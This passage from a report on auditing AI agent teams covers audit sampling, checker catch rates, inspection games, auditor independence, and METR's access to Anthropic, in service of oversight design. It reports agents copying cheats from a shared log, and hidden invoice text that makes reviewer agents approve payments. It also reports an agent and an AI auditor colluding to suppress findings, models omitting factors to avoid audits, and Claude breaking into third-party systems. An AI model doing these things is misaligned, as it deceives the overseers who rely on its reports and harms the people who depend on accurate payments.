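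Secrecy limits what outsiders can see even if the company has kept every record. The company may withhold a purchasing agent's instructions because they could reveal the highest price it will pay, and a model vendor may refuse to disclose details of its model or the model's full reasoning. Tree-structured logs help a little, because the company can prove that one payment belongs to the log without revealing the rest. But an auditor who sees only a hash of the instructions can't judge whether they were proper, even though the hash can confirm that they haven't changed.

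The company should let the agents' software add entries to the audit log but should not let the agents read it, because agents may copy cheats they find in a shared record, as Vaid's agents did.

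## How much of the work has to be checked?

Good records help only if somebody reads them, and agents produce more than people can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that anyone overseeing an agent has to follow its intermediate steps as well as its results, and that both arrive too fast to review meaningfully.

In June 2025, a software company set out to double the number of code changes per engineer by using AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the number of proposed changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer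 wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, which implies that about four times as many changes as before received no written comment from a person.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that the reversal rate excludes faults nobody noticed. An outside auditor of the accounts-payable team has even less human review to rely on, and has to decide how many of March's 10,000 payments to check.

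### What a clean sample proves

Auditors of human organisations rarely check everything. ISA 530, the international standard on sampling, defines audit sampling as checking only some of the items in a population, with every item having a chance of selection, to draw a conclusion about the whole. New Zealand has adopted the standard as the External Reporting Board's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026). The American equivalent is the PCAOB's *AS 2315*.

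The auditor starts by choosing a tolerable rate, which is the highest error rate that would still be acceptable. If a share p of all payments is wrong, a payment picked at random is right with probability 1 − p, and n such payments are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants a clean sample to be unlikely, say at most 5%, if the error rate is as high as p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

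n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The sample size n is 59 for a tolerable error rate of 5% and 299 for a rate of 1%. Similarly, in a PCAOB example, 60 items without an error support the conclusion that the rate is below 5%. At five minutes per payment, checking 299 payments takes about 25 hours.

These numbers apply only if the sample contains no errors. An auditor who wants to tolerate one error in the sample needs 93 payments instead of 59, or 473 instead of 299. If the evidence for a selected payment is missing and no other procedure can replace it, both standards require the auditor to count that payment as an error. The auditor of an agent team should therefore not swap a payment that has no trace for one that has a trace.

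The number of payments the agents make barely affects how large a sample is needed. A sample of 299 works about as well for a million payments as for 10,000. However, the result is an error rate, and a 1% error rate across a million payments means 10,000 wrong payments.

Even for the accounts-payable team, a clean sample leaves a lot of room. If 299 payments turn out to be right, up to about 100 of the 10,000 could still be wrong. The sample is also very likely to miss a rare fraud. If there are five fraudulent payments, each has a 3% chance of selection, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

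1 − (1 − 0.0299)⁵ ≈ 14%

To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the auditor would have to check about 4,500 payments, which would take about 375 hours. Sampling works well for finding out whether a team makes many mistakes, but poorly for finding a few thefts.

Some questions need a method other than sampling. A sample from the team's own log cannot show whether the log is complete, so the auditor still needs the bank's list. The PCAOB also says that sampling generally does not suit controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties. Whether the matcher's account can send money depends on how the system is set up, so trying once to send money from it is a better test than checking 299 old payments.

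### When checkers miss errors

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every wrong payment in the sample. Auditors call the danger that they don't "nonsampling risk", and the PCAOB notes that it would remain even if they examined every item. If the checker catches only a share s of the errors, the formula becomes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − sp)

A checker that catches half the errors needs 598 clean payments, instead of 299, to rule out an error rate of 1%.

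Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) made this adjustment for agents' traces in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. To rule out a 5% rate of problems, they planned on about 75 traces for human readers, assumed to catch 80% of problems, and about 120 for AI readers, assumed to catch 50%. They then had two models look for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. GPT-5.4 caught 93% of one kind and 25% of another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17% of the cases in which a tool had failed. These estimates are rough because people confirmed few flaws of some kinds. At a catch rate of 25%, the auditor would need 1,197 clean payments to rule out an error rate of 1%.

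Checkers also raise false alarms. The sample sizes that Mohl and colleagues calculated assume that people confirm every suspected problem before counting it. If nobody confirms the alarms, the auditor can still correct for them. A checker with catch rate s and false-positive rate f flags a share F = sπ + f(1 − π) of the payments, where π is the true error rate, so

π = (F − f) / (s − f)

If a checker flags 3% of the sample, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of good payments, the best estimate of the error rate is (0.03 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. If the false-positive rate were 3%, the checker could flag 3% of the sample even if it contained no errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when nobody knows how reliable the human checkers are, one check per item generally cannot establish the true error rate. Some payments then need a second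 check or an expert's ruling.

### Errors that come in batches

An agent may handle ten invoices in one session, and reading the whole session is easier than reading ten separate fragments. An auditor might therefore open 30 sessions and check all 300 payments in them. But a matcher that misreads one delivery record may misread the next one too, so ten payments from one session give less information than ten unrelated ones. The formula for correlated reviewers also applies to payments. If errors in the same batch have a correlation of 0.3, a batch of ten gives as much information as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 2.7, unrelated payments, and all 300 give as much as about 81. If all 300 are correct, the auditor can rule out error rates above roughly 3.6%, compared with 1% if the payments were unrelated.

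For this reason, the External Reporting Board warns against selecting blocks of consecutive items. Choosing 300 payments individually at random avoids the problem, even if the errors come in batches. Taking every fiftieth payment usually works too, unless the interval matches a pattern in the work. If the company ran ten copies of the matcher in strict rotation, every fiftieth payment would come from the same copy.

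Batches become useful once the auditor has found an error. The standard suggests looking for a feature that several errors share, such as a location or a period, and then examining every item that has it. With agents, the obvious features to try are the session, the model version and the instruction in effect at the time.

### Checking large and risky payments more often

In a simple random sample, a $50 payment is as likely to be selected as a $500,000 payment. Suppose the team's 10,000 payments add up to $30 million, and the 50 largest account for $10 million. The auditor can check all 50 and sample from the rest. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk, for instance because an error in it could be material by itself.

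For the remaining $20 million, the auditor can use monetary unit sampling, which samples dollars instead of payments. Software picks 299 dollars at random, and the auditor checks the payment that contains each one. The $8,400 carton payment has about a 12% chance of selection, and a $500 payment has less than 1%. If every selected payment is correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the money, or $200,000, went out in wrong payments. This method can miss many small thefts, since five hundred false invoices of $200 each add up to only half a percent of the money.

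Auditors can also check a larger share of the payments that look risky, such as those to a supplier that recently changed its bank account or those the reviewer first rejected. They must then correct for the uneven sampling when they estimate the total number of wrong payments. Suppose 200 payments went to changed accounts and 9,800 did not. The auditor checks 100 of the first group and finds four errors, and checks 200 of the second and finds one. Each payment checked in the first group represents two, and each in the second represents 49, so the estimate is 4 × 2 + 1 × 49 = 57 wrong payments. Ignoring the groups and scaling up five errors in 300 to all 10,000 payments would give 167. The estimate of 57 is still very uncertain, because a single error accounts for 49 of it.

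The auditor still needs to check ordinary payments at random, because the auditor may be wrong about which ones are risky. In the earlier example of the changed account number, nothing in the team's own files marked the payment as unusual.

### Why a new model or instruction starts a new population

Under ISA 530, the results from one subgroup of items apply only to that subgroup. When a company replaces an agent's model or edits its instructions, the payments made after the change are, in effect, the work of a different worker. If the model changed on March 16, an error-free sample from the first half of the month is not evidence about the second half.

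A sample spread over all of March still gives a valid estimate for March as a whole, but it is less informative about each version or about April. If the team used four versions in March, a sample of 299 contains about 75 payments from each, and finding no errors rules out only error rates above about 4% for any one version. To rule out error rates above 1% for each version, the auditor needs 299 payments from each, or 1,196 in all. A company that changes its prompts every week therefore costs much more to audit than one that changes them every quarter.

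The auditor can group the payments by version only if the log records the version, including unannounced changes by the model's vendor. After a minor change, such as a corrected spelling in a prompt, the auditor might reasonably pool the samples, but should say so in the report.

### Measuring the reviewers with planted errors

Most of these calculations require the checker's catch rate, which is slow to measure from naturally occurring errors. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a usable figure requires about 100 confirmed errors. Finding that many would mean reading about 1,000 items at an error rate of 10%, or all 10,000 of the team's payments at 1%.

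Planting errors is faster. The auditor adds 100 false invoices to the month's work, keeps the list secret from the team and the finance director, and arranges with the bank to hold any payment that results. If the reviewer agent catches 80, its catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. With only 20 planted invoices and 16 caught, the range would be 58% to 92%, which is too wide to be very useful. The auditor can also use the catch rate to estimate the number of real errors. If the same reviewer found 12 real errors during the month, there were probably about 15 (12 ÷ 0.8).

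Planted errors are a fair test of reviewers only if they are as hard to find as real ones, and they are often easier. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of the code that describes computer chips. The reviewers looked safer on artificial bugs than they were on real mistakes made by AI models. Auditors should therefore plant copies of past errors by the same team or similar ones, instead of inventing errors. The reviewers seldom missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code, so auditors should also measure false alarms. Asking the models to reason before giving a verdict, rather than after, removed much of this false rejection.

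Auditors can use the same test on human checkers, including their own staff, who may become careless after checking 200 correct payments in a row.

### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

The number of remaining errors can also be estimated without planting any. The mathematician George Pólya suggested a method in 1975, which Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, sets out and analyses. Two proofreaders read the same text separately. If there are e errors and the readers catch shares p and q of them, they find about a = pe and b = qe. If they work independently, they find about c = pqe of the same ones. Therefore

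e ≈ ab / c

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 wrong payments and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50. Together they have found 46, so about four remain undetected.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same problems. Suppose another 30 invoices contain hidden text that persuades both reviewers to approve them. Neither reviewer's count changes, so the formula still gives 50, but the true number is 80.

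Song's experiment with 150 planted errors shows how large this bias can be. Song reports that one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 different errors between them, including 35 that both found, so their separate totals add up to 120. Pólya's formula gives its highest estimate when the two totals are equal, which here is 60 × 60 ÷ 35, or about 103 errors. An auditor using it would have concluded that at most 18 errors remained, when there were actually 65. The two models came from different vendors, and two copies of the same model would probably do worse.

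A person and an AI reviewer may make a better pair than two AI reviewers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 5.1% for a person and an AI reviewer and 3.4% for two people. But low overlap doesn't prove independence. Both reviewers need the same task, because if one checks prices and the other checks bank accounts, they will find few of the same errors and the formula will give far too high an estimate. Even when the task is the same, an auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum if the reviewers are AI models.

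### Does the chance of an audit deter agents?

Besides measuring errors, a sample can discourage misconduct if it is unpredictable, as in Kofman and Lawarree's model of random external audits. Such checks are studied more generally in the theory of inspection games, where an inspector verifies that another party keeps to the rules (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them as surely and as soon as possible. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, traces the theory from work on arms control in the 1960s to its later use in auditing.

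Inspections deter if breaking the rules pays less, on average, than keeping them, which is the condition in *Timely inspection and deterrence*. Let g be the gain from an undetected violation, F the penalty for a detected one, and a the chance of detection. A violation earns (1 − a)g − aF on average, so it does not pay if

a > g / (g + F)

If the penalty for a violation is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If inspectors recognise only half the violations they look at, they have to inspect 20% of cases to reach that 10%. An auditor who checks 299 of 10,000 payments and recognises every fraud has a 3% chance of detecting any particular one. At that rate, the penalty for stealing $8,400 would have to exceed about $272,000 to deter the theft.

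In theory, when an inspector is free to choose how often to look, harsher penalties reduce inspections and leave the violation rate unchanged. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector $50 and catching a violation is worth $5,000. Inspecting is worthwhile only if more than 1% of cases are violations. In equilibrium, the violation rate settles at 1%, because the inspector would stop looking if it were lower and always look if it were higher. Raising the penalty from nine times the violator's gain to 19 times cuts the inspection rate from 10% to 5%, but violations stay at 1%. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives the same result for an AI that solves problems and an AI that audits it. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. An auditor can avoid this effect by committing to a fixed inspection rate in advance.

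All this assumes a violator who weighs gains against penalties. Some evidence that audits can influence AI models comes from training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models to earn points from an automatic scorer that gave some answers more points than they deserved. In a random share of cases, they replaced the score with a more reliable one and penalized the model for points it had not earned. They varied the audit rate and adjusted the size of the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant.

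| Audits during training | Size of fine | Trained model's answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% of cases | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% of cases | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent audits with small fines improved the answers, but rare audits with huge fines barely did. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the erratic training signal from occasional huge fines. Their models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger ones might respond differently.

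A deployed reviewer agent is different, because its model usually doesn't change when the auditor finds a mistake. An audit can affect its behaviour only if someone tells it about the audit or its memory includes an earlier one. Even then the effect varies. In Cahyono's experiment, a penalty message greatly changed one model's behaviour but hardly affected two others. Sampling therefore probably deters the people who configure the team more than it deters the agents, because those people can lose their jobs and can retrain or replace an agent that keeps failing.

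Predictable rules are easier for people, and possibly agents, to evade. If the auditor always checks payments above $10,000, somebody can split an $18,000 invoice in two. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing every answer above a fixed threshold of suspicion. They found a small excess of answers just below the threshold, 3.7% compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance. Per audit, random checks improved the answers about as much as targeted ones. Random checks also kept the share of answers audited fixed, whereas the targeted rule audited 8.2% instead of the intended 5%.

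A company might also use the agents' own reports to decide what to check, for instance by sending people every payment the reviewer expresses doubt about. This gives the reviewer a reason not to express doubt. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studied models that had to report which factors had influenced a decision. When reporting a factor made an audit more likely, a simulated rational agent left factors out. It became truthful again under a minimum audit rate that did not depend on its report. Five real language models showed the same tendency, though the study treats this only as a sign of the effect's direction. The accounts-payable auditor should therefore give every payment some chance of selection, whatever the reviewer wrote about it.

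The auditor should also draw the sample after the company has sent the month's records to an outside witness. If the company learns the sample before then, it can tidy up those payments and leave the rest.

### People checking a sample, or AI checking everything

Software can read all 10,000 traces, which is impractical for people. Suppose 100 of the team's payments are wrong. A person who checks 299 payments at random will find about three of them. An AI checker that reads all 10,000, catches half the errors and wrongly flags 1% of good payments will find 50 and raise 99 false alarms. People can sort through those 149 flags in about 12 hours, half the time it takes to check the sample.

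The advantage is even greater when fraud is rare. With five fraudulent payments, the human sample has a 14% chance of including at least one. The AI checker has a 97% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.5⁵) if it has an independent 50% chance of missing each. But if all five use a trick the model can't detect, it will catch none of them, however many payments it reads.

*The End of Code Review* argues for replacing human inspection, but concedes that an unsure human reviewer will usually say so, while a language model may silently approve the work. It proposes training reviewer agents to answer "I don't know" when appropriate. It also acknowledges that no defence fully protects against instructions hidden in the material under review, which is a good reason to keep some human checks that do not depend on the AI's verdict.

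An AI checker also can't reveal how much it missed. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the error rate among the items it did not select for human review:

remaining error rate = π(1 − R) / (1 − b)

where π is the error rate before the check, R is the share of errors among the selected items, and b is the share of all items selected. In the example, π is 1%, R is 50% and b is 1.49%, so the remaining rate is about 0.5%. The check has halved the error rate, but the company can know this only if it knows R. To measure it, people have to check some payments that the AI passed, chosen at random.

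Two methods use human checks to decide how much AI output can go out unreviewed:

- In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts first check a set of pilot answers. The method then picks the rule that releases the most answers automatically while keeping the error rate among them below a chosen limit, with a known probability of getting this wrong. The pilot tasks must resemble the later ones, so a change in the kind of invoices would undermine the guarantee.
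- *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) keeps checking as the work goes on. Over a long run, it holds uncaught errors below a target even if the AI adapts to past audits.

Both assume the human verdict is correct. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) says it is still an open question how to design the best audits when verification is noisy or partial.

The samples checked in practice can be very small. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a team of agents that finds and analyses research papers. Another agent audited a random sample of 30 papers at each of three steps. It agreed with 90% of the decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of those made after reading the full text, and it found no errors in the figures extracted from 30 papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers per step themselves. They call this a sanity check, which is a fair description,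 because finding no errors in 30 items rules out only error rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence.

A sensible plan for the accounts-payable team would combine the methods. Fixed programs would compare every payment with the supplier register and the bank's list, and an AI checker would read every trace. People would then check the 50 largest payments, the 150 or so that the AI flagged, and 299 others chosen at random. Checking these roughly 500 payments would take about 42 hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all of them. Each change of model or instructions during the month would add as much as 25 hours. The auditor would also need time to ask suppliers and the warehouse about doubtful cases.

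### Re-running random parts of an agent's output

An auditor may also want to know whether the model named in the log wrote the text. A company could promise a strong reviewer model and quietly use a cheaper one, or somebody could insert a sentence into the reviewer's report. *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) proposes checking this by sampling too.

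A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each depending on the text so far. With the same model, settings, random seed, software and hardware, it produces the same text every time. The auditor can therefore give a copy of the model, run under the same conditions, the original prompt and the first part of the output, let it write the next 50 tokens, and compare those tokens with the record. In a test with the open model Llama 3, generating a 792-token answer took 32.13 seconds, and regenerating only the last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about a twelfth as long.

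If an output has k segments, of which f are false, and each of q checkers re-runs r segments at random, the chance that at least one of them finds a false segment is

1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r segments from k. With 20 segments and two false ones, five checkers who re-run one segment each have about a 41% chance of success, and ten have about 65%. Ten checkers with two segments each reach 88%. But those ten re-run 20 segments in total, as many as the whole output contains, because they often pick the same ones. A single auditor who chose 13 different segments would do slightly better. The method saves the most when the company has replaced the entire output, since any one segment then reveals it.

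The re-run must use identical hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of Nvidia processor and tried to verify it on another, tiny rounding differences made genuine output fail the check. The auditor also needs a copy of the model, so most closed models can't be checked this way unless the vendor re-runs them. A match, like a record from attested hardware, shows only where the text came from, not whether it is right.

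## Who can act as the outside auditor, with what access and under what rules?

Most tests an auditor would want to run on an agent team require the company's cooperation, and some require the model vendor's. An auditor who depends on the company for both access and a fee may be reluctant to criticise it.

Accountants' professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not, based mostly on financial and personal ties. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that this is too crude for auditing AI agents, because an auditor with no financial ties to the company may still use the same model as the agents or rely on logs that the company could have rewritten.

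### Three scores for independence

They propose instead asking three questions about every audit and scoring each answer from 0 to 3. The last column uses the evidence grades for records.

| Score | Who controls the auditor? | What technology does the auditor share with the team? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The team, which reviews itself | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agents themselves |
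| 1 | The same management, through a second team | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the vendor |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | A vendor that invents a record before sealing it |
| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI components, and the auditor gets the data independently | Only someone who has compromised the attested hardware |

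An audit's grade is the lowest of its three scores. For example, an audit gets a 0 if a regulator appoints the auditor (3) but the auditor runs the team's own model (0) on the agents' accounts of themselves (0). If the auditor or the team won't disclose what technology it uses, the technology score can't exceed 1.

Suppose the accounts-payable company hires an accounting firm and lodges its log's roots with an insurer. The firm scores 2 for control and 2 for evidence. If it reads the traces with a model from the same family as the reviewer agent's, it scores 0 for technology, and the whole audit's grade is also 0. Switching to another vendor's model and separate tools would raise the grade to 2 without changing the firm or the logs. A person who redoes a check from the original documents scores 3 for technology on that check.

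An ordinary accounting firm can't score 3 for control, because its client pays it. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that almost no auditors would score 3.

### A procurement agent audited in three ways

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the scores to a hypothetical agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery records and flags anything that doesn't match. They consider four faults:

- Text hidden in a supplier's note makes the agent drop a warning.
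- An invoice arrives twice, the second time with different payee details.
- An operator rewrites the log of warnings afterwards.
- The agent and an AI auditor secretly coordinate to suppress a finding.

In the first configuration, the agent writes a monthly report on its own controls. In the second, the company's internal auditors re-check the work with another agent from the same model family, using ordinary logs. In the third, an outside firm re-checks it with a different vendor's model and a fixed program, and attested hardware produces the records.

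The model asks how likely each audit is to find and report a fault that the procurement agent missed:

detection rate = d × c

where d is the chance that the auditor reports a fault once found, and c is the chance of finding it. The rate is zero if the fault leaves no usable trace in the records. Ghanem and Al-Bander set d at 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 for control scores of 0 to 3. For c, they use the common-cause model with a 10% miss rate. They assume that shared causes account for 90%, 70%, 46% and 5% of the auditor's misses at technology scores of 0 to 3, which gives catch rates of 9.9%, 29.0%, 50.9% and 85.9%.

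The result is 5.9% (0.6 × 9.9%) for the internal auditors and 77.3% (0.9 × 85.9%) for the outside firm. The outside firm's result rises to 90% for faults that a program or a tamper-evident log always exposes. The table shows four more combinations from the same model.

| Audit | Scores (control, technology, evidence) | Hidden text | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
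| Agent reports on itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed logs | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 51.6% |
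| Regulator's auditor, different technology, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A score of 2 on everything | 2, 2, 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated these percentages from values they chose, not from measurements of a real system, and they warn readers not to quote them as expected detection rates. Within a plausible range of assumptions, the internal team's 5.9% could be from 2.0% to 15.7%. The outside firm's 77.3% relies on their assumption that shared causes explain only 5% of its misses. If the share were 46%, as they assume for a model from a different vendor, the rate would fall to 45.8%.

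The model also leaves out everything that human auditors find for themselves. An internal team that phoned suppliers about changed bank details would probably catch more than 5.9% of duplicate invoices. The model doesn't count false alarms either, so an auditor that flagged every payment would look perfect.

The comparison between the fourth and fifth audits is probably its most useful result. Hiring an outside firm that uses the team's own model family raises the worst detection rate to 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and better records reaches 51.6%, even though its manager may have configured the agents. The exact ratio means little, but a company that pays for an outside audit should ask which model the auditor will use.

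### Should the lowest score decide?

The argument for using the lowest score is that a single weakness is enough to let someone get an undeserved clean report. A corrupt auditor will sign a false report however good the logs are, and an honest auditor can't tell that an objection was rewritten if the log hides the change. Averaging the scores would let strengths in other areas conceal the weakness.

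Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule on all 64 combinations of scores, comparing each grade with the model's worst detection rate across the four faults. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, the average of the three scores overstated the protection in 92.2% of combinations, and the lowest score did so in 26.6%. Their product overstated it in 15.6%, but understated it more often. This comparison somewhat favours multiplication, since the model's detection rate is itself a product.

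The rule's main flaw is that the three scales are not directly comparable, as Ghanem and Al-Bander admit. A 2 for control is not necessarily as strong as a 2 for technology. Splitting one level of the control scale into two would change the grades of some audits, even if the audits themselves stayed the same. In the model, an audit with scores of 1, 2 and 3 is labelled weakest on control, but its technology lowers the detection rate more (50.9% against 60%).

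As a result, the grades sometimes rank audits wrongly. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on everything for high-risk systems, but the audit with exactly those grades has a lower worst detection rate than the internal team with different technology, which gets a 1. The regulator's auditor with ordinary logs also gets a 1 but detects none of the rewritten logs, while the outside firm with the team's model family gets a 0 and detects 90% of them.

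A low grade is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two audits, though it is a good reason to check which score caused it. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three scores, which would let an insurer that worries mainly about rewritten logs check the score relevant to that risk.

### What has access meant in practice?

The best-documented recent case of an outsider examining a company's AI is METR's work at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assesses whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, a much vaguer question than whether a team paid the right suppliers. But like most auditors of an agent team, METR sees only what the company agrees to show it.

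In a pilot in early 2026, METR examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) received answers to more than two dozen questions and a version of Anthropic's report with five passages omitted from the public version.

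METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

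The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, the three reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. However, they saw only the examples that Anthropic had chosen to include in the internal report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff would get access similar to that of employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can still require redactions.

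METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify those that relied on redacted evidence. The companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

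*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a best estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure but hid how close it was to the threshold of two.

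Preparing records for an outsider can also expose gaps in a company's own search. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real third-party systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling material for METR discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An auditor should therefore request the complete list of records and an explanation of how the company compiled it, not just the records the company considers relevant.

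Some critics think this arrangement falls well short of an audit. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses the social ties. The terms announced in October, a month after SE Gyges wrote, only partly answer these objections. Six people are still few for a company of Anthropic's size, and an evaluator that Anthropic chose can't score 3 for control. METR's published disagreements show that an evaluator without legal powers can be candid, but they don't show what would happen after a very damaging finding.

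Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the deeper objection that an evaluator's verdict depends on judgement outsiders can't examine, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public. This is less of a problem for the accounts-payable team, because the auditor can ask the bank which account received the $8,400. But if the auditor reported that two agents had colluded and the company redacted their messages, outsiders couldn't check the finding.

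### How much assurance should an audit give?

An audit report should state how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for companies that develop the most advanced models. Brundage, formerly head of policy at OpenAI, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of these companies.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Can detect | Can miss | Rough cost |
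|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks' work, relying heavily on the company's statements | Glaring gaps and failures | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months of direct evidence from selected areas | Negligence and selective reporting | Sophisticated fraud, or problems elsewhere | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access to everything over several years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
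| 4 | Hardware checks, several audit teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 soon for the leading companies. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. METR's review, which was based on Anthropic's internal report, looks like level 1. Access similar to an employee's could support level 2.

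The levels measure something different from Ghanem and Al-Bander's scores. An auditor with unlimited access to a log that the company can rewrite still scores only 1 for evidence. The levels and scores overlap at level 3, which requires somebody other than the audited company to pay.

These prices are for auditing a whole AI developer, so an accounts-payable audit should cost far less. Several of the proposed rules would still be useful in its contract:

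- The auditor can read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and can interview staff.
- The auditor can run tests where the company can't watch, so that nobody can prepare the agents for them.
- If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion. Financial auditors similarly qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, when they can't get enough evidence.
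- The conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change, for example when the company replaces the reviewer's model.

The company can grant most of this access itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls an arrangement like the accounts-payable team "singular governance", meaning that one organisation governs every agent. The exception is information held by the model's vendor, so the company should negotiate the auditor's access to it when signing the vendor's contract.

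It is unclear who would audit such a unit. Fortune (2026) reports Brundage's view that accounting and testing firms could move into AI auditing, or that startups could do it. An accounting firm already knows how to confirm a payment, but may need outside specialists to test the agents.

### Which rules reach a team used only inside a company?

For a payments team, the strictest rules come from financial law. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting every year and keep supporting evidence. The company's outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls, although many smaller companies are exempt from this requirement. Section 404 applies whether people or agents operate the controls, so it covers the accounts-payable team if the team's mistakes could materially affect the accounts.

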